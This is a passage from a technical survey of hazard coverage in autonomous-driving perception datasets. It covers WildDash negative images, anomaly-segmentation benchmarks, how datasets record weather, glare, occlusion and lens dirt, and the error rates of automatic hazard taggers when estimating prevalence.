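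The 144 negative images from 2022 are a better basis. Training on WildDash 2 raised the negative score by 4.0 points and the regular score by 4.6. The negative images belong to the hidden benchmark, so mix150 hadn't trained on them. The simplest explanation for the gains is that mix150 recognises people and vehicles better everywhere, including in a sports hall. Zendel and his co-authors don't report how many pixels either network flagged as invalid, or how much of the score came from matched objects and how much from refusals. They list the negative images among the groups with a significant loss of performance, which confirms that these images are hard but doesn't explain why.

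Some evidence on self-assessment comes from the networks' confidence. A segmentation network calculates a raw value $z_c$ for each class at each pixel and converts the values into shares that add up to 1:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}.$$

The network gives each known class a share, and the largest share is its confidence. There is no share for "none of these", but ideally the shares are more even when the image shows something strange. Zendel and colleagues report that the best 2018 network was much less confident on altered and out-of-scope images, and they suggest discarding labels with low confidence. They don't make this claim for noise and abstract images, where the labels tended to follow the texture of the noise. They also give no figures or threshold. A tester would have to set the threshold on other images and check how many good labels it removes from images of ordinary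 streets.

### Snow as a border case or a negative case

Like the sunlit wet road, a picture of snow can be a border case or a negative case, depending on the stated domain. WildDash covers driving all over the world, so a snow-covered road is a positive image in its "road covering" cluster, and an algorithm that answers "invalid" loses points. A carmaker that has approved its system only for bare roads would count that answer as correct.

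Zendel and colleagues acknowledge that the border is ambiguous, and they don't consider an image a clear negative case just because the task definition doesn't mention the situation. Accepting both answers avoids some disputes, but it doesn't test whether a system declines when it should. In light snow, a system approved only for bare roads may label every pixel correctly and get full marks, although its maker would want it to hand control back to the driver. Pixel scores don't measure that decision, so testing it requires a separate verdict for the whole image, such as "outside the approved conditions", and a written definition of those conditions to compare it with.

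### Unknown objects in ordinary streets

A car is more likely to encounter a strange object in a normal scene, such as a mattress on the motorway, than an entirely strange scene, such as an aquarium. When there is a mattress on the motorway, the system should label the road and the other cars as usual but decline to name the mattress. Several benchmarks now test this task. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *A Benchmark for Anomaly Segmentation*, contrast it with the 15 negative images of WildDash, where the strange content isn't an object within a normal scene.

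| Dataset | Test images | Source of the unknown objects | Share of pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes Static | 1,000 | Pasted into Cityscapes images | 2.1% |
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found | 275 | Small items on real roads | 0.2% |
| StreetHazards (CAOS) | 1,500 | 3D models in a driving simulator | 1.0% |
| BDD-Anomaly (CAOS) | 361 | Real motorcycles and trains | 0.8% |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomaly track | 100 | Photographs from the web | 13.8% |
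| SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacle track | 327 | Real objects on the road | 0.1% |
| ISSU, single images | 980 | Real objects on Indian roads | 2.2% |
| ISSU, video clips | 1,140 | Real objects on Indian roads | 1.2% |

The main design problem is to include enough unknown objects without adding visual cues that reveal them. *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (2019) solved this partly by pasting the objects into existing photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues object that a pasted object often has the wrong lighting or orientation, so a detector may respond to the editing instead of the object. For their CAOS benchmark, they therefore rendered 250 kinds of object inside a simulator, with correct light and shadows. Laskar and colleagues argue, in effect, that few researchers use these simulated scenes because they look too unlike real photographs. The other half of CAOS uses real photographs but has only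 two kinds of unknown object, motorcycles and trains, which count as unknown because they were removed from the training images.

*SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) has two tracks of real photographs, one with 26 kinds of unknown object and the other with 31 kinds of road obstacle. The labels are secret. In the obstacle track, a system only has to detect whether anything is lying on the road, which avoids arguments about whether a rickshaw is an unknown object or an unusual car.

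Benchmarks for unknown objects don't replace negative images for visual hazards. Chan and colleagues define an anomaly as an object that fits no class, so a car seen through a dirty lens doesn't count. Their benchmark still marks regions as void where a strong difference from Cityscapes makes the label ambiguous, and they leave 85 images of night scenes and extreme weather, including snowstorms, out of their numerical experiments. ISSU includes rain and poor light, but its annotators labelled unknown objects only on the road or within two metres of it and marked the others as void.

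### How to score a detector of unknown objects

The detector gives each pixel a strangeness score, and the tester chooses a threshold above which pixels count as unknown. Precision is the share of flagged pixels that belong to unknown objects, and recall is the share of unknown pixels that the detector flags. Average precision (AP) is the area under the precision-recall curve over all thresholds. FPR95 is the share of normal pixels that the detector flags at the threshold where it flags 95 percent of unknown pixels.

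Even a low FPR95 can mean many false positives, because unknown objects cover so few pixels. In a million pixels from the obstacle track, about 1,200 show an obstacle, 390,800 show clear road, and the rest are void. To detect 95 percent of the obstacle pixels, or 1,140, a detector with an FPR95 of 16.6 percent also flags about 65,000 pixels of clear road. At 0.8 percent it flags about 3,100, which is nearly three false pixels for each correct one. At 0.04 percent it flags about 160.

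The next table shows results on SegmentMeIfYouCan. The first two rows are from its 2021 paper, and the other two are from *SAFe* (Delić, Runtas and colleagues, 2026).

| Method | Anomaly track, AP | FPR95 | Obstacle track, AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence (maximum softmax) | 28.0% | 72.0% | 15.7% | 16.6% |
| Maximised entropy | 85.5% | 15.0% | 85.1% | 0.8% |
| UNO (2024) | 96.3% | 2.0% | 93.2% | 0.2% |
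| SAFe (2026) | 95.9% | 4.1% | 95.5% | 0.04% |

The method in the first row relies on low confidence, much the same signal that Zendel and colleagues had proposed for negative images. It works badly for objects. Hendrycks and colleagues had already found that confidence also drops at the outlines of ordinary objects, where one class meets another, which causes many false alarms. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) likewise reports poor results for this and similar simple methods. Low confidence might still work better for whole images, because a tester can average confidence over all pixels, but these benchmarks don't measure that.

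Maximised entropy trains the network on additional images of objects outside the known classes so that its predictions for them are uncertain. UNO also trains with examples of unknown objects. Such examples are not essential, since *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports an AP of 92.8 percent on the anomaly track without them and without retraining the network.

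Pixel scores also favour large objects, so Chan and colleagues count connected patches of unknown pixels too. In 2021, maximised entropy had an AP of 85.5 percent on the anomaly track, but at a medium overlap threshold it found 147 of the 262 patches and reported 421 false ones, about four per image.

The SAFe results are also relevant to the dispute about pasted objects. On the Fishyscapes validation images, the method has an AP of 99.6 percent for pasted objects but 81.3 percent for real objects on the road. The real objects are much smaller, so the editing probably isn't the only reason for the gap.

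### Results on unfamiliar roads

Laskar and colleagues built ISSU to score known and unknown classes together. Its test images have labels for both the 19 Cityscapes classes and unknown objects, so a tester can measure how many correct labels are lost when a detector looks for unknown objects. The measure is an mIoU that also penalises known pixels flagged as unknown, so a program that flags every pixel as unknown would score 0.

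The following results are for single images. The last column shows the mIoU that remains when the threshold is low enough to catch 95 percent of the unknown pixels.

| Method and training images | AP | FPR95 | mIoU, known classes only | mIoU with 95% of unknown pixels caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNO, Indian roads | 71.4% | 3.0% | 73.7% | 68.4% |
| UNO, Cityscapes | 55.5% | 92.9% | 68.1% | 12.0% |
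| SAFe, Indian roads | 58.8% | 17.7% | 64.5% | 23.7% |
| SAFe, Cityscapes | 32.1% | 16.9% | 52.7% | 24.5% |

UNO does well if it has trained on similar roads. But after training on Cityscapes, it has to flag 93 percent of the normal pixels to catch nearly all the unknown ones, which makes the segmentation useless. If false alarms are limited to 5 percent of the normal pixels, the mIoU recovers to 65.6 percent, but UNO misses about a fifth of the unknown pixels. For a carmaker, this result is more informative than an AP of 96 percent on SegmentMeIfYouCan because it shows how much detection or segmentation quality is lost at each setting.

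A different camera can have a similar effect. The video clips in ISSU come from a consumer dashcam with lower image quality than the training cameras. UNO's FPR95 rises from 3.0 to 89.7 percent on these clips, even when UNO is trained on Indian roads. The clips also show different scenes, so the camera may not be the only cause. Still, any hazard that makes familiar things look unfamiliar could cause many refusals.

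SAFe has a false alarm rate of about 17 percent with either set of training images. It compares the appearance of each small area with what is usual for the known classes, then averages the result over whole objects. A separate segmentation model then finds road, pavement, terrain, vegetation and sky, and SAFe sets the strangeness score there to the minimum. On the real items in Fishyscapes, this last step raised AP from 77.2 to 81.3 percent but raised FPR95 from 6.7 to 11.0 percent, possibly because the segmentation model sometimes labels an item on the road as road, which gives the item the minimum score.

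At 17 percent false alarms, SAFe still loses more than half of its mIoU, probably because many of the false alarms fall on small classes, which count as much as large ones in that average. SAFe is also slow. Delić and colleagues report that it takes 7.7 seconds to process an image of 2,048 by 1,024 pixels on a workstation graphics card, during which a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels 107 metres.

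## What other driving datasets record about weather, glare, occlusion and dirty sensors

Most driving datasets have no published hazard audit, so the main evidence about their contents is their makers' own records. These are fairly good for rain, snow and night, and one dataset, ACDC, also has 1,000 labelled images of fog. The records are much less detailed for hazards that arise at the camera. Of the nine datasets compared below, only one has a count of images with a dirty lens, and none has a clear record of reflections or sensor faults.

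### How these records differ from an audit

An auditor starts from a list of hazards and looks for an image of each, while the makers of a dataset usually start from the images and give each one a few tags. BDD100K, a large collection of dashcam videos from the United States, is an example. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *BDD100K*, took one frame from each of 100,000 videos and tagged it with one of six kinds of weather, one of six kinds of scene and one of three times of day.

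These tags are coarse. Each frame gets only one weather tag, so it can be tagged as rain and night but not as rain and fog. The rain tag covers everything from drizzle to a downpour that hides the next car. Hazards without a tag aren't recorded. If a low sun blinds the camera on a cloudless morning, the frame probably gets the tags for clear weather and daytime, which make it look like one of the easiest in the collection.

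Every image has tags, so they can be used to count the images that show a given condition. This is an advantage over an audit, where the auditor can stop after finding one good example.

The descriptions of other well-known datasets are even more general. Zendel and his co-authors say that IDD, a dataset of 10,000 frames from Indian cities, shows mainly clear daylight, as Mapillary Vistas does. IDD's frames also come from only 150 drives. *ACDC* mentions nuScenes, a dataset with boxes around objects, as one that covers adverse conditions. A carmaker cannot tell from these descriptions whether the datasets contain fog.

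### Rain, fog and snow

A limited literature search found no separate survey that counts images by condition across driving datasets. *ACDC* comes closest. It compares eight segmentation datasets with adverse conditions and gives the number of labelled images for each of four conditions, but doesn't explain how the images were counted.

| Dataset | Adverse images | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
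| Foggy Driving | 101 | 101 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Foggy Zurich | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nighttime Driving | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Dark Zurich | 201 | 0 | 201 | 0 | 0 |
| Raincouver | 326 | 0 | 95 | 326 | 0 |
| WildDash (first version) | 226 | 10 | 13 | 13 | 26 |
| BDD100K (segmentation part) | 1,346 | 23 | 345 | 213 | 765 |
| ACDC | 4,006 | 1,000 | 1,006 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Fog was the rarest condition before ACDC. The other seven datasets have a total of 174 images of fog, 552 of rain, 704 of night and 791 of snow. Nearly all the snow images come from BDD100K.

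The comparison lists 226 images for WildDash, which is the whole first version, including the 15 negative images. At most 62 of them show any of the four conditions. The others contain hazards such as glare, blur or a dirty windscreen, for which the comparison has no column.

ACDC contains images recorded in Switzerland, with only one of its four conditions in each recording. It has no images of fog with rain or fog at night, for example. This makes it easier to attribute a drop in score to fog than in WildDash 2, where hazards usually occur together. ACDC's snow images include both falling snow and snow on the ground, which would be in two different clusters in WildDash.

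The team mounted the camera behind the windscreen in fog, rain and snow, but in front of it at night and in clear weather. This complicates comparisons with clear weather, because drops, wipers and reflections on the glass can appear in the rainy images but not in the clear ones. If a network scores lower in rain, the glass may be part of the reason.

Annotators often mark hidden areas as void, and ACDC addresses this by labelling each image in two steps. An annotator first labels the adverse image on its own and leaves doubtful pixels blank. They then use a picture of the same place in clear weather, and the video around the frame, to fill in or correct what they can. A building hidden by fog can therefore still get a label and count towards the score. A separate mask marks every pixel whose label changed in the second step, which shows where the hazard made the image unreadable. Labelling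 took 3.3 hours per image on average, or more than 13,000 hours in total, which helps explain why most of the other datasets are small.

BDD100K's annotators labelled images taken in adverse conditions the same way as clear ones, and *ACDC* reports severe errors in the resulting labels. An auditor who insists on valid ground truth, as Zendel's group did for stereo matching, might reject many of the 1,346 adverse images.

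Other datasets record weather for other sensors or tasks. Princeton's web page *Adverse Weather Driving Datasets* lists Seeing Through Fog, which has 12,000 samples in varied weather and light and 1,500 measurements from a fog chamber. Experimenters can control the fog in the chamber, but the scene is not a real road. Heriot-Watt University divides its RADIATE dataset into seven kinds of recording, including night on a motorway and rain, fog and snow in suburbs. All the night recordings come from a motorway and none of the rainy ones do, so a tester can't easily separate the effect of darkness from that of the road. The objects are labelled on radar images, which makes the dataset less useful for testing cameras.

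### Night

According to *ACDC*, 40 percent of BDD100K's images for object detection show night scenes, but only 345 of its 10,000 images for segmentation do. Yu and colleagues say they sampled the 10,000 video clips for segmentation at random from the whole collection, but a random sample would contain about 4,000 night scenes. Either the sample wasn't random or the two papers count different things. A carmaker who needs night images for segmentation shouldn't rely on the figure for the whole dataset.

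Yu and colleagues also measured how much the time of day affects object detection. They trained a detector three times, with 30,000 images each time, and tested it on daytime and non-daytime images. The table gives average precision in percent.

| Training images | Tested on daytime | Tested on other times |
|---|---|---|
| Daytime | 30.6 | 23.6 |
| Other times | 25.9 | 25.3 |
| Random mix | 29.5 | 26.0 |

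The detector trained on daytime images scored 7 points lower on non-daytime images than on daytime ones. Training only on non-daytime images recovered less than 2 of those points, so unfamiliarity with such images explains only a small part of the drop. The rest probably comes from darkness, though the scenes may also differ in other ways.

Newer datasets still contain far more daytime than nighttime driving. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) introduces KITScenes LongTail, a collection of 1,000 nine-second driving scenarios chosen for being rare or difficult. Night counts as one of the rare conditions, and 88 percent of the scenarios were recorded by day, leaving about 120 at other times. Adverse weather is another reason for including a scenario, but the term covers several conditions.

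### Glare, overexposure and reflections

Glare is much harder to find in the records than rain or snow. Neither BDD100K nor ACDC describes a tag for it. Both must contain some glare, since headlamps and street lamps easily overexpose parts of a night image, but nobody can look up which images have it or how many there are.

Two smaller datasets deliberately include glare. *Adver-City* (Karvat and Givigi, 2024) presents 110 computer-generated scenarios with more than 24,000 frames, meant for collaborative perception, in which several vehicles or roadside units share what their sensors detect. Its six weather conditions are clear, light rain, heavy rain, fog, fog with heavy rain, and glare. A single BDD100K weather tag can't record fog with heavy rain. The second dataset, PeSOTIF, contains 1,126 difficult traffic images. *A Comparative Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models for 2D Object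 Detection* (Zhou, Ding and colleagues, 2026) shows an example from PeSOTIF in which severe glare from oncoming traffic could hide a pedestrian or another car.

The datasets record reflections even less well. Wet roads reflect lamps and cars, so ACDC's 1,000 rainy images probably include many reflections, but ACDC tags them only as "rain". A tester checking whether a network mistakes a car's reflection for a real car would have to search those images by eye, though the rain tag reduces the search from 4,006 images to 1,000.

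### Occlusion

BDD100K has the most detailed record of occlusion because its annotators marked it for each object instead of each image. About half of the boxed objects in the single frames are occluded, and about 7 percent are truncated (cut off by the edge of the image). In the object-tracking videos, Yu and colleagues count 2.2 million of the 3.3 million boxes as occluded, or 67 percent. The share is 58 percent for people, 65 percent for cars and 79 percent for bicycles.

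These occlusion marks don't distinguish a car with a lamp post in front of it from one that is almost completely hidden, but they do show how common occlusion is. Other datasets of city streets must contain a lot of it too, even if their makers didn't record it.

*SinD 2.0* (2026), a dataset of drone footage from junctions with traffic lights in several cities, labels risky scenes with severe visual occlusion. The labels seem to describe what road users can't see, because a pedestrian behind a van is usually visible from above. They are useful for testing how a car should behave near a blocked view, but the images don't test whether its camera can recognise a half-hidden pedestrian.

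### Dirt, water and distortion at the lens

A front camera usually sits behind the windscreen, while parking cameras are mostly outside, where mud and water reach the lens directly. WoodScape contains images from four outside cameras per car. *WoodScape* (Yogamani, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) reports 5,000 images in which annotators outlined soiled areas and classed them as opaque or transparent. Opaque soiling is usually mud or dust, and transparent soiling is usually water or ice. But water can also look opaque, so the classes don't show how many images contain mud and how many contain drops.

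*Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2025) examines the published labels, which now have four classes. 5,000 of the original 76,448 images are public. Clear areas make up 39 percent of the pixels, transparent soiling 12 percent, semi-transparent soiling 19 percent and opaque soiling 30 percent. Dirt or water covers about 61 percent of the average image, probably far more than on an ordinary drive.

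The 5,000 images are also less varied than 5,000 unrelated images would be. They typically come in runs of seven or eight consecutive frames from the same camera and scene, which makes about 625 to 715 runs. WoodScape's public version splits frames from the same run between the training and test sets, so a network can be trained on one frame of a smear and tested on another recorded moments later. The 2025 paper offers a different split that avoids this. ACDC avoids it by separating the sets by location and using frames at least 20 seconds or 50 metres apart.

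WoodScape's soiling labels mark the dirt on the lens but don't identify what is behind it. They can test whether a system detects a dirty lens, but not how much the dirt harms segmentation. *Let's Get Dirty* (2019) adds artificial soiling to clean images that already have segmentation labels. A neural network generates both the dirt pattern and a mask of the affected area. The method produced dirty versions of WoodScape and Cityscapes. A tester can compare results on the same street with and without dirt, though the comparison depends on how realistic the artificial dirt is.

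WoodScape also covers lens distortion, of which WildDash 2 has almost no severe examples. Its fisheye lenses cover 190 degrees and bend straight lines strongly, especially near the edges. Yogamani and colleagues found that a person detector's average precision on these images rose from 12 percent to 45 percent after it was trained on them. WoodScape has no tag for distortion because every image is distorted, so an auditor who searched only the tags would miss this hazard.

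### Sensor faults

The dataset papers compared here don't report tags for dead pixels, reception noise, wrong colours or lost frames. Yogamani and colleagues describe quality checks at every stage of data collection, and such checks would tend to remove faulty frames before anyone labels them. Removing these frames makes the data better for training but less useful for testing how a system responds to a damaged camera.

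Camera specifications can supply some of the missing information. WoodScape's camera has a rolling shutter, which can make fast-moving cars look slanted, so its images of fast traffic are a good place to start looking for this effect. The specification doesn't show whether the effect is visible in any of them.

### Datasets compared by condition

The table combines these records. "Counted" means that a published source gives the number of images, scenarios or labelled objects for at least part of the dataset. "Present" means that the condition appears but is uncounted, and "no record" means that no record was found. A dash means that the descriptions consulted don't make clear whether the condition is present. Mapillary Vistas, IDD and nuScenes would have dashes in every column, because phrases such as "mostly clear weather" don't show whether a particular condition is present.

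| Dataset | Rain | Fog | Snow | Night | Glare | Reflections | Occlusion | Dirty lens | Sensor faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | no record | no record | no record | no record | – | – | – | – | – |
| BDD100K | counted | counted | counted | counted | no record | no record | counted | no record | no record |
| WoodScape | no record | no record | no record | no record | no record | no record | no record | counted | no record |
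| Dark Zurich | counted (0) | counted (0) | counted (0) | counted | – | – | – | – | – |
| Seeing Through Fog | – | counted | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| ACDC | counted | counted | counted | counted | no record | no record | no record | no record | no record |
| PeSOTIF | present | present | present | – | present | – | – | – | – |
| Adver-City | present | present | no record | – | present | – | – | – | – |
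| KITScenes LongTail | – | – | – | counted | – | – | – | – | – |

The table has no positive entries for reflections or sensor faults, and one each for occlusion and dirty lenses. Glare has two, but neither includes a count, and one is for a computer-generated dataset.

A dataset with an empty column may still contain images of that condition. ACDC has no record of occlusion, but most of its footage comes from towns, where parked cars often hide other things. An empty column for sensor faults is more likely to mean that the dataset has no such images, because dataset makers try to avoid or discard them. In both cases, the only way to be sure is to search the images.

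### Datasets built from other hazard lists

Some dataset makers start from a list of hazards, as an auditor does. Many of these lists come from work on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), the subject of the international standard ISO 21448. SOTIF deals with harm caused by a system's limits when nothing is broken. For example, glare that keeps a working camera from detecting a pedestrian is a SOTIF problem, but a broken cable is not. Engineers in this field call the conditions that expose such limits "triggering conditions", and many of these are also visual hazards.

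PeSOTIF includes such a list, with images from accident videos, its own camera experiments and existing datasets. It divides the images into two main groups. The environment group contains rain, snow, airborne particles and difficult light, and the object group contains animals, obstacles and road users with an unusual appearance or posture. The table compares this list with the ten WildDash clusters. The matches are approximate because neither list was designed to match the other.

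| WildDash cluster | Closest entries on PeSOTIF's list |
|---|---|
| Blur | None |
| Road covering | Puddles, snow on the ground |
| Distortion | None |
| Hood | None |
| Occlusion | Overlapping and occluded road users |
| Overexposure | Direct sunlight, full-beam headlamps |
| Particles | Falling snow, haze, dust, vehicle emissions |
| Windscreen | Stains from rain or snow |
| Underexposure | Shadows |
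| Variations | Customised or overturned cars, people lying on the ground |

PeSOTIF groups most environmental hazards by cause, while WildDash groups them by visible effect. Rain is one category in PeSOTIF, but in WildDash it can count as particles, windscreen or road covering. A list of causes is more convenient for planning a recording, since a team can go out when it rains. But a raindrop on the glass and a puddle on the road cause different errors, so a list of effects is more useful for explaining them. PeSOTIF has no clear counterpart to three WildDash clusters that concern the camera or its mounting, and WildDash has no cluster for animals or fallen objects.

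Starting from a list of hazards doesn't guarantee that a dataset covers them either. According to its paper, PeSOTIF doesn't yet include many of the conditions on its list, so the list alone isn't enough for a reflections entry in the table above. Three experienced drivers labelled the road users in the dataset, marking 2,555 as hard to recognise and 2,778 as normal. A tester can therefore score the hard-to-recognise objects separately, which isn't possible with one severity label for the whole image.

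Zhou and colleagues say that KITTI, nuScenes and BDD100K often underrepresent failures in adverse environments, but they give no counts. The claim is doubtful for night driving, because a large share of the images in BDD100K's detection part were taken at night. The researchers also compared ten vision-language models from 2024 and 2025 (general models that accept both images and text) with two specialised object detectors on PeSOTIF. On images with natural hazards, Google's Gemini 3 had the best average precision at an overlap threshold of 0.5. On images with "handcraft" hazards, such as synthetic glare, the older detector YOLOv5 did best.

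This suggests that a ranking on artificial hazards may not hold for natural ones. It doesn't prove this, because the two groups show different scenes, and PeSOTIF's handcraft category also includes real effects caused by people, such as headlamps and construction dust. Still, it is a reason to be cautious about Adver-City, the artificially soiled images and other simulated tests.

The largest of these hazard lists underlies a simulated dataset on IEEE DataPort, a website for research data. Bao's *Comprehensively Evaluating the Perception Systems of Autonomous Vehicles Against Hazards* describes 70 hazards in four categories. Judging by the folder names, these are weather, traffic participants, road structure and traffic facilities such as signs. Three of the four concern what is in the scene, whereas several WildDash clusters concern the camera. The difference may be smaller than it appears,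 because the description also mentions raindrops on the lens, which could belong under weather.

The images come from a simulator, so a tester can change one hazard without changing the rest of the scene. For example, humidity rises from 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten, and the hazard "animals carrying goods" has a version with the animals and one without. The 2015 stereo experiment lacked this kind of controlled series. The simulator can also use a genetic algorithm to search for settings that cause many detection errors. The algorithm tries a set of scenes, keeps the settings that cause the most errors and varies them for the next round. The folders show 30 rounds of 20 scenes. As with hazard frames, the error rate on these scenes does not indicate the error rate in ordinary driving.

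In their journal article about the collection, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) report that the detectors YOLO and Faster R-CNN both had much room for improvement, and that ChatGPT4 did slightly worse than YOLO. They also say that the simulator can be used to measure how comprehensively a vehicle has faced different hazards. That measure covers only the 70 hazards on their list, so a vehicle could face all of them without ever meeting a hazard that the list omits.

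The public collection is missing most of its images, so it is less complete than a reader might expect from the number 70. Bao deleted them to save space, but kept the first sample of each sub-experiment and the simulator for making new images. An auditor can see which hazards the simulator is meant to produce, but would have to generate most of the test images before judging whether they are acceptable.

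## Automatic tagging and the errors it adds to coverage figures

Looking at each of a million frames for five seconds would take one person almost 1,400 hours, or about 35 working weeks. Automatic taggers can do much of this work, but even a few false alarms can make a dataset seem to contain a hazard that it lacks. Zendel's group trained ten classifiers on WildDash 2 to speed up the search. The particle classifier flags 23 percent of frames, although only 7 percent contain fog, rain or snow in the air. In tests from 2025 and 2026, vision-language models recognised snow and dense daytime fog well but missed nearly all light fog at night.

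### The WildDash 2 classifiers

Zendel and his co-authors trained a separate classifier for each risk cluster to label frames none, low or high. Each classifier is a ResNet50, a standard 50-layer image-recognition network, pretrained on other images. The team shrank the frames to 768 by 432 pixels so that the classifiers could process large amounts of video quickly. Because severe hazards are rare in most clusters, they also used focal loss, a training rule that gives more weight to images the network still classifies poorly. They trained on a random 80 percent of the frames and tested on the rest.

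The paper gives each classifier's accuracy and the counts behind it. The last two columns below come from those counts.

| Risk cluster | Accuracy | Accuracy if every frame is labelled "none" | Severe frames labelled "high" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variations | 94.4% | 94.0% | 0 of 4 |
| Hood | 93.1% | 61.7% | 187 of 206 |
| Overexposure | 91.4% | 85.5% | 41 of 90 |
| Particles | 80.0% | 92.7% | 11 of 23 |
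| Road covering | 79.5% | 73.8% | 57 of 108 |
| Underexposure | 78.5% | 85.9% | 46 of 68 |
| Windscreen | 75.1% | 63.3% | 27 of 49 |
| Distortion | 73.5% | 89.5% | no severe frames |
| Occlusion | 57.2% | 22.1% | 281 of 468 |
| Blur | 53.0% | 51.3% | 21 of 63 |

The variations classifier has the highest accuracy but is close to useless. Of its 1,061 test frames, 997 show no unusual vehicles or people, so a program that always outputs "none" is right 94.0 percent of the time. The classifier gets only five more frames right than that program, and it doesn't label any of the four severe frames "high".

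The macro F1 score makes this failure visible. For each class,

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN},$$

and the macro score is the plain average over the classes, so a class with four frames counts as much as one with 997. For variations, $F_1$ is 0.97 for "none", 0.20 for "low" and 0 for "high", which gives a macro score of 0.39.

Accuracy can also understate a classifier's usefulness. The particles classifier is less accurate than the program that always answers "none", but it flags 22 of the 23 severe frames as at least "low".

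Automatic tagging is least accurate for blur, and about two thirds of the errors are confusions between "none" and "low". Shrinking the images may be one reason, since a five-pixel smear in a frame originally 1,920 pixels wide shrinks to two pixels. Inconsistent labels could be another.

### How much searching the classifiers save

According to the paper, the classifiers cut the effort of finding interesting frames about tenfold for six clusters: road covering, hood, occlusion, overexposure, windscreen and underexposure. The paper doesn't explain how the team arrived at this figure, but the counts allow a rough check.

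The underexposure classifier labels 68 percent of severely underexposed frames "high", along with 6.3 percent of other frames. If 1 percent of the frames in raw video are severely underexposed, about 10 percent of the frames labeled "high" will be real cases. A person would then check about ten labeled frames to find each one, instead of a hundred frames of raw video.

For occlusion, the claim is harder to believe. The classifier labels 60 percent of severely occluded frames "high", but also 22.4 percent of other frames. At these rates the saving can't exceed a factor of 0.60/0.224, or 2.7, however rare severe occlusion is. Zendel and his co-authors recommend also using the classifier's confidence. Keeping only the most confident answers might save more, but it would also miss more severely occluded frames.

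They call the classifiers prototypes and write that 5,000 frames are too few to identify hazards reliably in arbitrary driving images.

### Correcting a prevalence estimate

Prevalence is the share of frames that contain a hazard. The particle counts show how far off a tagger's estimate of prevalence can be.

| Annotators' label | Classifier: high | Classifier: low | Classifier: none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
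| High | 11 | 11 | 1 | 23 |
| Low | 9 | 35 | 10 | 54 |
| None | 45 | 136 | 803 | 984 |
| Total | 65 | 182 | 814 | 1,061 |

The annotators mark 77 frames (7.3 percent) as containing particles, while the classifier tags 247 (23.3 percent). The classifier correctly tags 66 of the 77, but it also wrongly tags 181 others, because there are almost 13 times as many frames without particles as with them.

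Other classifiers flag too few frames. The overexposure classifier flags 116 when 154 are overexposed. The occlusion classifier flags 803, close to the true total of 827, but only because its 110 misses and 86 false alarms nearly cancel out.

If the error rates are known, an auditor can correct the estimate. Let $s$ be the share of hazard frames that the tagger flags, $f$ the share of hazard-free frames that it flags, and $p$ the true prevalence. The tagger then flags a share $q$ of all frames, where

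$$q = sp + f(1-p), \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{q-f}{s-f}.$$

Epidemiologists use the same correction for imperfect medical tests. For particles, $s$ is 66/77 = 0.857 and $f$ is 181/984 = 0.184. If the classifier flags 20 percent of a new dataset, the corrected prevalence is (0.200 − 0.184)/(0.857 − 0.184), or 2.4 percent.

This result is very uncertain because, with 984 frames, the margin of error for $f$ is about ±2.4 percentage points. If the true value of $f$ is 16.0 percent, the corrected prevalence is 5.7 percent, and if it is 20.8 percent, the formula gives a negative number. The new dataset could therefore have particles in anywhere from none to nearly 6 percent of its frames.

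The correction also assumes that the tagger makes errors at the same rates on the new dataset, which is often false. Suppose a dataset has no fog, rain or snow, but dirty windscreens raise the false alarm rate to 25 percent. The formula then gives a prevalence of 9.8 percent for a hazard that isn't there. WildDash 2 frames are unusually difficult, so an easier dataset may cause fewer false alarms. With a false alarm rate of 10 percent and a true prevalence of 5 percent, the classifier would flag 13.8 percent of frames and the corrected estimate would be −6.8 percent. An auditor can at least tell from a clearly negative result that the error rates don't fit the new dataset.

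The share of hazard frames the classifier finds can change too, because it depends on severity. The classifier flags 96 percent of frames with severe particles but 81 percent of those with light ones, so it will miss a larger share in a dataset that contains mostly thin mist.

Checking random samples from the new dataset by hand is safer. Suppose the tagger flags 20,000 of 100,000 frames. A person checks 200 flagged frames and finds 24 real cases, then checks 200 unflagged frames and finds one. That suggests 2,400 real cases among the flagged frames and 400 among the unflagged ones, for a prevalence of 2.8 percent. The estimate of 400 is based on a single case, so it would be worth checking more unflagged frames.

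### Proposing images and reporting coverage

False alarms do little harm if the tagger only proposes images for a person to confirm. In a dataset of 100,000 frames where 1 percent contain particles, the classifier would flag about 19,000. At five seconds per frame, a person could check these in 26 hours, compared with 139 hours for the whole dataset. They could finish much sooner by starting with the frames about which the classifier is most confident, because an audit needs only one acceptable image per checklist entry.

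Missed frames are the bigger problem. Judging by its average on WildDash 2, the classifier has a 14 percent chance of missing the only frame with particles in a dataset. A coverage gap is therefore weaker evidence that the hazard is absent if the person checked only the flagged frames.

If the auditor counts every flagged hazard as covered without checking, a single false alarm can make a missing hazard appear covered. At a false alarm rate of 18.4 percent, the probability of at least one false alarm in 20 images without particles is $1 - 0.816^{20}$, or 98 percent. The overexposure classifier has a false alarm rate of 1.3 percent, but in 400 images without overexposure the probability is still over 99 percent. These figures assume that the errors are independent. A large enough dataset would therefore appear to cover nearly every hazard, even those absent from its images.

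Even after correction, a prevalence estimate with a margin of error of several percentage points can't show whether a dataset contains one image of a hazard or none. Even a correct "particles" tag doesn't show which checklist entry the image fits, or whether an auditor would accept it.

### Vision-language models and weather

The WildDash 2 classifiers recognise only the ten clusters they were trained on, but with a vision-language model, an auditor can add a hazard by writing a new question.

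Yoo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm*, tested three such models on 800 frames from Seeing Through Fog, with 100 for each combination of four weather conditions and two times of day. The answer "fog" counted as correct for both light and dense fog. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B.

| Weather label in the dataset | Day | Night |
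|---|---|---|
| Snow | 89% | 90% |
| Dense fog | 96% | 65% |
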